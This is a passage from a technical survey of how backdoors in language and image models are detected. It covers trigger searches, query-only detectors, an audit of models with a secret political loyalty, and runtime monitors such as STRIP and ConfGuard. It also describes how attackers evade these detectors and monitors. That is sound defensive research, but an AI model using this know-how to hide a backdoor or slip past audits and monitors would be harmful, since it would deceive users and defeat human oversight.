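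Putting the trigger on the list gives the defender a large advantage. A defender who tries the whole vocabulary will eventually find a single-word trigger such as "pls", which is in the benchmark, but not a phrase such as "the year is 2027". Part of a phrase was enough to activate some of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, but a defender can't count on that. If the trigger is a famous person, the defender has to suspect already that this person might be the trigger.

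Some models also misbehaved in response to almost any candidate trigger. In one test, 97% of random candidates made a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters classify harmful messages as safe, so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another version of the same model, which was supposed to refuse harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Three gradient-based searches never found the planted trigger and instead kept finding strings that work as general jailbreaks.

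To tell jailbreaks from triggers, Hughes and colleagues used the model's internals. They measured how strongly the model's tendency to refuse depends on the input and the weights together, and called this quantity σ₁. A trigger seems to route the request around the normal refusal process, which makes σ₁ drop. For each candidate c, they calculated:

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

For payloads other than answering harmful requests, the researchers replaced refusal with the relevant behavior. Among candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time, keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. The paper gives the cutoff as 0.70 in its description of the method but 0.80 in its results. The filter therefore needs a test with a cutoff fixed in advance, on models that weren't used to choose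 it.

The search can succeed without finding the exact trigger. The researchers trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it up to 97% of the time, with ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had apparently learned a broader category than the attacker intended.

Poisoning hardly changed most scores on ordinary benchmarks, but it moved scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, by up to 10 percentage points. TruthfulQA scores fell when the backdoor suppressed refusals and rose when it changed the tone of answers. Hughes and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts as another clue to a backdoor. However, they measured the shifts against matching clean models, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

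### Triggers that use the model's own parts

Detectors that look for unusual activations rely on a backdoor making the model work in an unusual way. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that may not do this. The Gaperon language models, with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, contain harmless backdoors that their developers planted during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. A certain sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German.

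The researchers looked for the attention heads that carry out the switch. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a large model has many hundreds of them. The researchers gave the model a text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French or German continuation became. They then ran a similar experiment without triggers, using English texts and texts already in French or German, to find the heads that normally control the output language.

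The two lists shared three to six of their top ten heads. This gives a Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The trigger seems to act partly through the same components that make the model continue a French text in French.

A detector that checks only whether those heads are behaving strangely could therefore miss the backdoor. A better test might be whether their activity fits the request, since a strong signal for French is odd when the prompt is in English apart from three Latin words. Lasnier and colleagues suggest monitoring such heads but didn't measure how often this would catch a trigger. Switching off the heads is unattractive because the model needs them for ordinary French and German.

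Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons had acquired in pretraining. If a neuron already has a recognizable function, a change to it can give a defender a clue about what the fine-tuning taught. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors, from the weights, but it requires a clean base model, so it wouldn't help with a backdoor introduced in pretraining.

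Reused components also make functional attribution harder, because it works best when the backdoor and ordinary answers depend on different changes to the weights. Keenan and colleagues tested it on language models backdoored through fine-tuning. In the Gaperon models, the trigger shares several heads with ordinary French and German, so trusted examples in those languages might move together with triggered inputs and make them look normal. Using trusted examples only in English might avoid this, but the detector could then flag innocent French text. Running the method on the Gaperon models, whose triggers are already public, would show how much this matters.

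## Experiments with query access: testing a model from outside

An API customer can send a model many inputs and compare the answers, but can't compute gradients or read activations. Comparing answers can make up for much of this missing access when the model is an image classifier, but for much less of it when the model is a language model.

### B3D: estimating gradients from scores

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, adapted the idea behind Neural Cleanse to a model that returns only probabilities. Their method, B3D, also looks for a label that a suspiciously small patch can force on any image. For each label, it works as follows:

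1. For every pixel, keep a probability that the pixel is part of the trigger and a best guess at its color.
2. Draw 50 random masks using those probabilities, apply each to a batch of clean images, and query the model.
3. Give each mask a loss, which is low if the mask is small and the model assigns the images to the target label.
4. Use the losses to estimate how to change the probabilities.
5. Try 50 random variations of the colors and adjust the colors in the same way.
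6. Repeat until the mask and colors stop improving.

The estimated gradient for the mask is

(1/k) · Σⱼ F(mⱼ, p) · 2(mⱼ − q)

Here k is the number of masks (50), mⱼ is the j-th mask, q holds the current probabilities, p is the current color pattern, and F is the loss. A mask is 1 at the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose a pixel has a probability of 0.5, and the search draws two masks. The mask that includes the pixel has a loss of 1, and the mask that leaves it out has a loss of 3. The two terms are 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 3 × 2 × (−0.5) = −3, and their average is −1. The negative sign means the loss falls as the pixel's probability rises, so the search raises that probability. A single estimate is noisy because all the other pixels vary at the same time, but the errors tend to cancel out over many steps.

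The estimate for the colors is similar:

(1/(kσ)) · Σⱼ F(q, g(θ + σεⱼ)) · εⱼ

θ holds the current color settings, εⱼ is random noise from a bell curve, and σ, set to 0.1, controls the size of the variations. The function g converts the settings into valid pixel values.

Each step requires 100 loss values, and each loss value requires one query for every image in the batch. Dong and colleagues ran the search until it converged and don't report the total number of queries. With 32 images per batch, 1,000 steps per label and ten labels, the search would take 32 million queries. A provider that charged a tenth of a cent per image would bill $32,000 for the test.

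After searching every label, B3D applies Neural Cleanse's outlier score to the mask sizes. It also flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median, because the outlier score is unreliable with few labels. The researchers added this rule to Neural Cleanse too and ran both methods on the same 572 models. They also tested a version of B3D that uses synthetic images, for defenders who have no clean ones.

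| Models | Neural Cleanse | B3D | B3D, synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, backdoored: detected | 148 of 150 | 147 of 150 | 148 of 150 |
| CIFAR-10, clean: flagged | 8 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| GTSRB, backdoored: detected | 129 of 129 | 129 of 129 | 129 of 129 |
| GTSRB, clean: flagged | 0 of 43 | 0 of 43 | 0 of 43 |
| ImageNet (ten classes), backdoored: detected | 144 of 150 | 142 of 150 | 142 of 150 |
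| ImageNet (ten classes), clean: flagged | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

B3D matched Neural Cleanse without using gradients. Its lower false positive rate on CIFAR-10 comes from the kind of mask it favors, not from query access. Neural Cleanse allows a pixel to be partly covered, so it sometimes finds a faint mask that spreads over much of the image but whose values add up to a small total. B3D pushes each pixel toward being either fully covered or uncovered, which a defender with gradients could also do. On VGG-16, a different network design, each method flagged one of 50 clean models.

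Both methods were less reliable at identifying the target label. On the road-sign models with one-pixel triggers, B3D flagged at least one label besides the target in 33 of 43 cases, and Neural Cleanse did so in 29. Some of these extra labels may reflect real backdoors. The researchers examined one CIFAR-10 model with two flagged labels and concluded that poisoning had accidentally created a second backdoor.

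The synthetic images have to be spread evenly over the labels. If the model already classified most of them as "airplane", a tiny change would make it classify them all that way, and the label would look suspicious even in a model without a backdoor. B3D therefore starts from random noise and uses queries to adjust each image until the model gives it the intended label. This worked for the small images in CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but the larger ImageNet images required an image generator.

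Every patch in the main tests covered less than 1% of the image. B3D also assumes that the trigger works on any image, so it probably shares Neural Cleanse's weaknesses with large or class-specific triggers.

### AEVA: using only the label

B3D can't run on an API that returns only a label. A small change to an image usually leaves the label the same, so most queries wouldn't show which direction to search. *AEVA* solves this by working near the boundary between two labels, where tiny changes do flip the label.

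To test whether "speed limit" is a backdoor target, the defender takes a picture of another sign and uses real speed-limit pictures to move it close to the point where the model's answer changes. The defender then sends the model random variations of the picture and estimates a gradient from the returned labels. By repeating these estimates, the defender searches for a small change that makes the model answer "speed limit".

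This change is usually spread over many pixels in a clean model, but in a backdoored one it often has a sharp peak where the trigger would be, because those pixels have an unusually strong effect on the answer. AEVA records the height of the peak as a share of the whole change. In one CIFAR-10 model, about 47% of the peaks for the backdoored label were no higher than those for clean labels. Because a single picture is not enough, AEVA takes the highest peak over many pictures. If the pictures were independent, the chance of missing the backdoor with six of them would be 0.47⁶, or about 1%, but they aren't fully independent because they all pass through the same model.

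The method then compares the highest peaks across labels and flags outliers. In tests with 240 backdoored and 240 clean models per dataset, it had these results:

| Dataset | Correct target label found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.7% | 2.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 96.7% | 0.8% |

The detection rates are based on a strict criterion, under which a backdoored model counted as detected only if AEVA flagged the right label and no other. The paper describes AEVA's overall performance as comparable to that of Neural Cleanse and another full-access method.

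AEVA needs 40 clean images per class. The peak may show where a patch belongs, but it isn't a working trigger that the defender can add to other images to demonstrate the backdoor. AEVA also fails on large triggers, because they spread the change over more pixels. On TinyImageNet, its detection rate was at least 71.7% for patches smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, or about 5% of the image, and it couldn't identify the target label for larger ones. Like Neural Cleanse, it has trouble when many labels have backdoors. Its alarm threshold came from a separate set of backdoored and clean models, which a customer with access to one API would not have.

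### MNTD: learning from practice models

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD, a method that trains thousands of small models for the same task as the suspect model, half of them with backdoors, and learns how the two groups differ in their answers. It does not search for a trigger in the suspect model.

1. Train 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones on a small clean dataset. Choose the triggers, target labels and poisoning rates at random.
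2. Start with ten random inputs and send them to every practice model.
3. Join each model's ten sets of probabilities into one list. With ten labels, the list has 100 numbers.
4. Train a small classifier to predict from the list whether the model has a backdoor. At the same time, adjust the ten inputs so that their answers separate the groups better.
5. Send the finished inputs to the suspect model and classify its answers.

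The fourth step uses gradients, but only from models that the defender trained. The suspect has to answer just ten queries.

On MNIST, preparing each practice model took about 12 seconds on one graphics card, so preparing all 4,096 took about 14 hours. MNTD could then check a suspect model in less than three milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. At these speeds, MNTD saves computing time only if the defender checks more than about 860 models for the same task. With 256 practice models, preparation takes under an hour, and Xu and colleagues still report good results.

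The average AUROC was above 0.97 across tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews. The researchers also tried backdoors and models unlike those that MNTD had practiced on:

| What was new to the detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Larger triggers in new shapes | 0.89–1.00 |
| Payload that shifts every label to the next one | 0.99–1.00 |
| Backdoor added by changing the weights of a trained model | 0.99–1.00 |
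| Backdoor that becomes active only after the user fine-tunes the model | 0.93–0.99 |
| Practice models trained on a different but similar dataset | 0.83–1.00 |
| Network design missing from the practice models | 0.81–0.90 |

MNTD worked well on new triggers and payloads but less well on unfamiliar network designs, a common problem for API customers. The test on unfamiliar designs used only 32 suspect models of each type and far fewer practice models than the main experiment, so training MNTD on more practice models might improve the result.

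An attacker who knew the exact inputs and classifier could always evade MNTD. A later version adjusts only the ten inputs and chooses all the classifier's settings at random, so an attacker can't know them in advance. Against attackers who knew everything except those settings, it had an average AUROC of about 0.89.

Neural Cleanse did much worse in the MNTD test than in the B3D experiments. On CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, its AUROC was 0.54, whereas Dong and colleagues measured a detection accuracy of 95% on the same dataset. Their clean models were 89% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 61% in the MNTD test. They had also given Neural Cleanse an extra outlier rule. Either difference could have contributed, so a comparison on one set of models is weak evidence about which detector is better in general.

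### Why these methods don't carry over to free text

Even in MNTD's test on film reviews, the researchers fed the model lists of numbers in place of words. This let them adjust the inputs gradually, but a text API doesn't accept such lists.

With real words, the number of possible triggers quickly becomes too large. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of three-token phrases is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

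At 1,000 queries a second, trying each phrase once would take nearly 4,000 years. Many backdoors work only some of the time, so one try per phrase may not be enough.

In principle, B3D could keep a probability for every token instead of every pixel and draw random phrases. But its gradient estimate depends on some samples scoring better than others. The chance that one of 50 random phrases contains the exact trigger is about 4 in 10 trillion, and if only the exact trigger sets off the backdoor, the other phrases don't help B3D estimate which probabilities to raise. The search would be much easier if parts of the trigger also worked, as they did in many of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

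AEVA relies on blending two pictures until the model is undecided between their labels, and two sentences can't be blended in the same way. It also looks for one label that stands out from the others, but a chatbot has no short list of labels to compare. For MNTD, the main obstacle is the time needed to train the practice models. If fine-tuning one language model took an hour, fine-tuning 4,096 of them on the same machine would take about 171 days.

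The backdoors in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) respond to the emotional tone of a request, whatever words express it. A tester working through a list of phrases could miss such a backdoor, while one who thought to send angry messages might find it quickly.

### ICLScan: teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* avoids the search by testing how easily a language model learns a new backdoor. The tester makes up a trigger and writes a prompt with several example questions and answers. In a small share of them, the question contains the new trigger and the answer is the suspected payload. The tester then asks new questions with the made-up trigger and counts how often the model produces the payload.

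The method relies on the finding that backdoored models pick up the new trigger much more readily than clean models. If the success rate exceeds a threshold, the tester flags the model. The tester needs only text queries and doesn't have to train the model further or know the original trigger.

But the tester has to know the payload to write the examples. A tester who suspects 100 payloads has to repeat the test for each one, and may not be able to write a clear example of a subtle payload, such as slightly biased financial advice. The paper reports nearly perfect detection across its experiments, but the method did much worse in Bullwinkel and colleagues' comparison, so its accuracy seems to vary a lot between kinds of backdoor.

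In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) test models that write code by looking for vulnerabilities in the output instead of a fixed sentence. The tester still has to know what kind of harm to look for, but not the exact text the model will produce.

### An audit for secret loyalties

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) measured how much such prior knowledge helps. The paper tested three language models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged harmful action. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The models showed this loyalty in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition.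 They showed it at most once in 40 conversations without the condition, and at most once in 100 when the beneficiary was someone else.

The auditors used five simple techniques. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer, or wrote the start of a supposedly private scratchpad. They also prompted it without the usual chat format, and had it write the user's messages as well as its own. Each model gave 150 answers at each of five levels of knowledge. The table shows the share of answers that revealed the loyalty:

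| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the beneficiary | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | The condition and the beneficiary | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the condition alone didn't help, since the auditor still had to guess the right politician. Knowing the politician helped a little. At level 4, the most successful technique for the 7-billion-parameter model was simply asking it, which worked in 5 of 30 attempts.

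A real auditor would probably do worse than the table suggests. Language models often invent secret objectives when pressed for one. An AI judge flagged 106 answers across all the tests, but Lamerton and Roger confirmed only 71 of them by hand, which they could do because they knew the true loyalty. An auditor at level 1 who got three different confessions could not check them against the true loyalty.

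Another test used Petri, a program in which an AI auditor holds longer conversations with the model. In 20 conversations with each model at each level, the loyal behavior never appeared at the first three levels. At level 5, it appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations. But an untrained version of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, more than the loyal model did. Extreme prompts can draw bad answers from a clean model too, so a bad answer is not enough to show a hidden loyalty.

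Comparing possible beneficiaries is more informative. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the five simple techniques revealed a loyalty in 18% of answers when the auditor named the right politician and in 4% to 8% when the auditor named one of four others. An auditor could therefore test many combinations of condition and beneficiary and look for one with an unusually high rate. Testing 50 conditions with 200 people would involve 10,000 combinations. At 20 conversations each, that would take 200,000 conversations, and a judge would have to assess every one.

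Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive even for a moderately broad list. A large company might be able to afford 200,000 conversations for an important model, but random variation would also produce false leads. If a clean model gave loyal-looking answers in 30% of conversations, it would give them in at least 10 of 20 conversations about 4.8% of the time. Across 10,000 combinations, the auditor would have roughly 480 false leads to investigate.

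An auditor that has the correct condition and beneficiary can still fail to bring out the loyalty. In three other versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, the loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations. Petri was given both the condition and the beneficiary, but brought it out in only 0, 3 and 0 of 20 conversations. The auditor also has to write a conversation that triggers the loyalty, and the description of the condition may not be precise enough for that.

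### Too many inputs, or too little information

Some of these failures happen only because there are too many inputs to try. A tester who knew the three-token phrase could reveal the backdoor with a few queries. More computing power, better guesses, or any leak that narrows down the candidate inputs would also help. The signature backdoors described earlier are an exception, because the tester would have to forge a signature to trigger them.

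Query access can also fail after the tester finds an input that produces bad behavior, because the output doesn't show why the model produced it. Hughes and colleagues needed measurements from inside the model to distinguish planted triggers from general jailbreaks. The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model caused similar confusion at level 5 of the loyalty audit. More queries of the same kind would only have measured both models' rates more precisely.

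Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner addresses both problems, using leaked training examples for the first and attention patterns for the second. A customer whose API accepts unformatted prompts might still be able to collect the leaked text, but would have to judge candidate triggers by the model's outputs alone. Access to internals might also improve the loyalty audits. Lamerton and Roger suggest trying it but tested only query access.

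### Where query access works well

Confirming a suspected trigger takes few queries. If a trigger works on half of all prompts, the chance that it fails on ten in a row is about 0.1%. The tester should also send the same prompts without the trigger, and with a few unrelated strings in its place, to check that the trigger causes the misbehavior. The prompts usually don't have to match the ones the attacker used. According to *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, triggers that made models answer harmful requests from one dataset also worked on requests from three others.

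Query access also lets people test a model whose owner won't share it. Dong and colleagues have in mind hospitals, banks and governments that buy a finished system and want an outside inspector to check it. The inspector doesn't need to see the vendor's weights or training data.

Queries also test the system as it runs, including any filters around the model and any changes to its weights in memory. However, the inspector has to trust the vendor to run the same model for the test as for its customers.

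## Experiments on monitoring inputs and outputs in use

An attacker has to send the trigger to activate the backdoor, so a defender who monitors live traffic doesn't have to search for it as a tester does. The defender only has to judge each input, or the model's answer to it, as it arrives.

Xian, Wang and colleagues, in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, treat this as a statistical test on a single input. The defender gives the input a score and asks whether a clean input would be likely to score that high. Clean inputs alone are enough to limit the false positive rate. To keep it at or below α with confidence 1 − δ, the defender scores n clean inputs and sets the threshold at this quantile of the scores:

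1 − α + √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 clean inputs, a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate and 95% confidence, the quantile is 0.95 + 0.043, or about 0.993. The alarm goes off only for scores higher than 99.3% of the clean ones. A 1% limit would require more than 18,000 clean inputs. The guarantee no longer holds if ordinary traffic stops resembling the sample. No similar guarantee exists for the detection rate, so monitoring methods have to assume something about how triggers behave.

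### STRIP: blending the input with other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, assume that a trigger works on any image and is strong enough to control the answer even when the rest of the image changes. Later papers still use their method as a standard comparison. It works as follows:

1. Make N copies of the incoming image.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image.
3. Run the blends through the model and record the probabilities of all labels.
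4. Calculate the entropy of each prediction and take the average.
5. Flag the input if the average is below a threshold.

The score is

H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability of label i for blend n. Suppose there are ten labels, and the model gives one label 99% on every blend and spreads the other 1% evenly. The entropy is then about 0.11 bits. If the model gives every label 10%, the entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. A low score suggests that something in the input is fixing the answer.

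The score's formula measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much the predicted labels vary between blends. A model that was 99% sure of a different digit for every blend would also score 0.11 bits and cause a false alarm. This may partly explain why clean handwritten digits averaged only about 0.2 bits in their tests, compared with roughly 1 bit for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

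The defender sets the threshold by scoring clean images, fitting a bell curve to the scores and choosing a false positive rate. At a 1% false positive rate, STRIP missed none of the triggered CIFAR-10 photographs or road signs, with 2,000 triggered images in each test. It missed 1.85% of digits with a small square as the trigger, which contradicts the paper's statement that misses always stayed below 1% at this setting. Raising the false positive rate to 3% reduced the misses on these digits to 0.75%.

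STRIP works under two conditions that defeat Neural Cleanse. It separated clean images from triggered ones when the trigger was a faint Hello Kitty picture covering the whole photograph, though the gap between them was tiny. It also worked when each of the ten labels had its own backdoor. Most tests used 100 blends per image, but ten were enough for road signs, where the check added about 6 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond prediction.

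Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP can miss triggers that work only on certain classes. An attacker who knew the method could make clean and triggered images score alike, but clean images then scored above 3 bits, which a defender could notice. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extends the approach to text and audio. In text, the monitor replaces words instead of blending images. *RAP* (2021) points out that the monitor may replace the trigger word itself, which changes the prediction and makes the input look clean.

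### SCALE-UP: brightening the image

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead makes five copies of each image by multiplying every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11, with values capped at 1. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original label. In the copy multiplied by 11, every color value above about 0.09 reaches the maximum, so an ordinary photograph loses most of its detail and its label often changes. An image containing the trigger tends to keep its label.

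SCALE-UP needs only labels, whereas STRIP needs probabilities. It also did much better on triggers that aren't patches. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.989 | 0.971 |
| Faint pattern across the whole image | 0.671 | 0.816 |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 0.475 | 0.918 |
| Hidden pattern that differs for each image | 0.498 | 0.945 |

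STRIP was no better than guessing on the last two. SCALE-UP did worst on the faint pattern, and its score there fell further, to 0.763, on the larger images of Tiny ImageNet.

Guo and colleagues offer a proof that triggered images keep their label when brightened, but it covers only a simplified model with almost as many poisoned examples as clean ones. Their experiments are better evidence. With only 0.4% of the training data poisoned, SCALE-UP still had an AUROC above 0.95 on images where the trigger worked. Clean images in some classes also tend to keep their label when brightened, which causes false alarms. Correcting for this with 100 clean images per class raised the average AUROC only from 0.928 to 0.933. An attacker who knew the method reduced its AUROC to 0.467, but the resulting backdoor was easy to disrupt with random noise.

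### ONION: deleting words

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, assume that a trigger makes a text less natural. They measure this with perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the words of a text low probabilities. The monitor deletes each word in turn and calculates

score(wᵢ) = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole text and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor removes the word before passing the text on. One film review in their tests said that an actor's move "from little screen to big" would leave frowns "on mn more than a few faces". ONION removed the trigger "mn" and also the harmless word "screen". The backdoor stayed inactive, and the mistake didn't affect the verdict on the review.

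In tests of a BERT model on film reviews with a rare trigger word, ONION removed the trigger from 76% of the triggered reviews and cut the attack success rate from 100% to 38%. The attack worked on every review that kept the trigger and on 18% of those that lost it. ONION also deleted at least one word from 29% of clean reviews, but the model's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. Raising an alarm at every deletion would therefore produce too many false alarms, so the method is better suited to filtering text silently.

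The assumption fails when the trigger is a natural sentence. With an inserted sentence as the trigger, the success rate on the same task fell only to about 76%. *RAP* attributes such failures to fluent sentences having little effect on perplexity.

ONION doesn't send extra queries to the suspect model, but it runs a second language model, GPT-2, once for the full text and once more for each word. A 20-word review takes 21 runs. A 2,000-word prompt would take 2,001, each on a text of about 2,000 words.

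### ConfGuard: watching the model's certainty

A monitor can also examine the answer. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that a backdoored language model produces its payload with unusually steady certainty. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same payload and trains for three rounds, the model sees the payload 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. Once the payload begins, each next token is almost certain, whereas an ordinary answer usually reaches a point where several continuations are plausible.

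ConfGuard checks the probability of the most likely token at each step and raises an alarm when it exceeds 99% for more than ten tokens in a row. The defender needs no extra queries, clean data or second model. In one test, ConfGuard increased the average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

The researchers tried five kinds of trigger, including rare words, a sentence structure and Shakespearean style. The table shows average detection and false positive rates when the payload was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script:

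| Model | SIQA (multiple choice) | CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | UltraChat (open conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8% / 9.4% | 97.7% / 8.7% | 99.7% / 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% / 1.7% | 97.0% / 7.8% | 99.3% / 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.7% / 1.4% | 94.1% / 18.6% | 98.8% / 6.0% |

Some results were much worse than the averages. With a different payload, Qwen's false positive rate on CommonsenseQA reached 60% for rare-word triggers. The rates for open conversation were steadier, between 3% and 7% in all tests, but still too high for a busy service to interrupt every flagged answer. Requiring longer runs of high-probability tokens or raising the probability threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more payloads.

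Most of these tests used a poisoning rate of 10%. On CommonsenseQA, detection dropped at lower rates and approached 100% only at 15%. The method should also miss a payload shorter than 11 tokens, or one that varies with the request, such as insecure code. A widely copied text, such as a software license, might cause a false alarm because models memorize it too. In tests on clean training examples, false positive rates were mostly low, but the model had seen each example only a few times during fine-tuning.

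*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) argues that ConfGuard is impractical when one trigger has several payloads. This problem seems most likely if each payload is too rare for the model to memorize. If the model has memorized them all, it may be uncertain only about which payload to start.

The ConfGuard paper also tested ONION, counting a success when its filtering stopped the payload. With the script payload, ONION stopped between 1% and 20% of attacks triggered by sentence structure or style. Its results against rare-word triggers were erratic. On SIQA, it stopped 4% of these attacks with one payload and 66% with another, even though ONION reads only the input, which doesn't contain the payload. Some of the difference must therefore come from how the backdoored models responded to the filtered text, so these rates don't reliably show how often ONION finds a trigger.

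### STEP: triggers that are too strong or too fragile

STRIP and SCALE-UP check for triggers that survive a disturbance. STEP, a 2026 speech monitor by Wang and colleagues, also checks for triggers that break too easily. For example, a backdoor that responds to the echo of a particular room may stop working when the monitor adds a different echo, even though the person's voice remains recognizable.

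STEP first mixes the incoming recording with other people's speech. This should often change a clean recording's label, so a recording that keeps its label is suspicious. STEP then applies mild changes, such as background noise, echo, filtering and a different playback speed. A clean recording should usually keep its label under these changes, so one that switches label is suspicious. Two detectors trained only on clean recordings score the results, and STEP combines the scores.

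Combining mixing with mild changes gave a higher AUROC than either method alone on both the room-echo and fixed-tone triggers. On the echo, mixing alone had an AUROC of 0.581 and mild changes alone had 0.940, while the combination reached 0.957. On the tone, mixing alone reached 0.998 and mild changes alone 0.895, while the combination reached above 0.999. STRIP averaged 0.904 across the seven attacks, with 0.762 on the echo.

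SCALE-UP averaged 0.500, the same as guessing, because the speech model adjusted every recording to a standard volume, which canceled the amplification. On another speech system that didn't make this adjustment, SCALE-UP scored above 0.98. A customer who can't see how a service prepares its inputs wouldn't know which result to expect.

Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three phones. STEP detected every recording on which the attack worked. However, the attackers in the main tests had poisoned 20% of the training data, which is a large share. It is not known whether an attacker who knows the method could evade both tests. Wang and colleagues expect evasion to be difficult, because a trigger that survives mild distortion will tend to survive mixing too.

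### What each monitor needs

| Method | What the defender must see | Clean data | Extra runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Probabilities of all labels | A small set of images | 10 to 100 |
| SCALE-UP | Label | None, or some images per class | 5 |
| ONION | Input text | Examples for setting the threshold | None on the suspect model; one per word, plus one, on GPT-2 |
| ConfGuard | Probability of the most likely token | None | None |
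| STEP | Label | A set of recordings | 26 |

The extra runs don't depend on each other, so a provider can process them together. Guo and colleagues measured a delay of only about 5% for SCALE-UP when they did this, though an API customer would still pay for every query.

Wang and colleagues compare eleven monitoring methods that could work on speech. Six need access to the model's internals, as anomaly detection on activations does, and two of these also require retraining. The other five need only queries, and all except STRIP can work from the model's output labels alone. The paper lists SCALE-UP, one of these five, as making no assumption about the type of trigger, but it failed in the main experiment because of how the model processed sound.

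### Monitoring compared with testing before release

A monitor can't prove that a model has no backdoor. If the monitor raises no alarm for a year, the model may be clean, the attacker may be waiting to use the trigger, or the monitor may have missed a triggered input. Blocking a triggered input also doesn't remove the backdoor, as Guo and colleagues say of their own method.

The methods also differ in when they can raise an alarm. STRIP and STEP can finish before the system acts on a prediction, if the system can tolerate the delay. ConfGuard can't raise an alarm until the eleventh token of a suspicious sequence, which is early enough to stop a long command if the agent waits for the complete answer before running it. An alarm can't undo a payment the agent has already sent or a file it has already deleted, so the damage also depends on what the agent may do without approval.

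Triggers that look like ordinary content are the hardest to notice. A politician's name is natural in a question about politics, so it does not meet ONION's criterion for deletion, and the user may not realize it is a trigger. ConfGuard might still catch a fixed propaganda sentence in the answer, but would probably miss a slant that the model words differently each time.

Triggers are likely to be rare in live traffic, so most alarms on a busy service would be false, and the defender would need a second check to find the real attacks.

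Monitoring works on models that only the provider may inspect. A customer can run ConfGuard on a rented model if the API returns token probabilities, and SCALE-UP or STEP if it returns only labels. Monitoring might even help against some backdoors that work like digital signatures, which no practical number of test queries can reveal. In the loan example, changing an irrelevant digit would normally invalidate the signature and remove the approval. However, honest applications close to the cutoff might also lose approval after such a change, and an attacker could design a signature that survives small changes.

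A correct alarm also gives the defender an input that contains the trigger. Most of these methods don't show which part of the input is responsible, but the defender can find it by deleting parts and rerunning the model to see when the payload disappears. They can then search old logs for earlier uses of the trigger and test other models for the same backdoor.

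## Experiments with the training data and the training run

A developer who has the training data can delete poisoned examples before training the model that users will get, whereas a monitor can respond only once someone has used the trigger. Most methods for finding these examples first train a trial model on the suspect data, because poisoned examples are often easier to recognize by their effect on a model than by their appearance.

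### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, published one of the earliest methods. In a poisoned road-sign dataset, a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a yellow square have the same label. The network relies on the digits for one and on the square for the other, so their activations differ. The method looks for that difference:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
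2. Take all the examples with one label and record their activations in a late layer.
3. Subtract the average, and find the direction v along which the activations vary most.
4. Score each example by how far it lies from the average along v.
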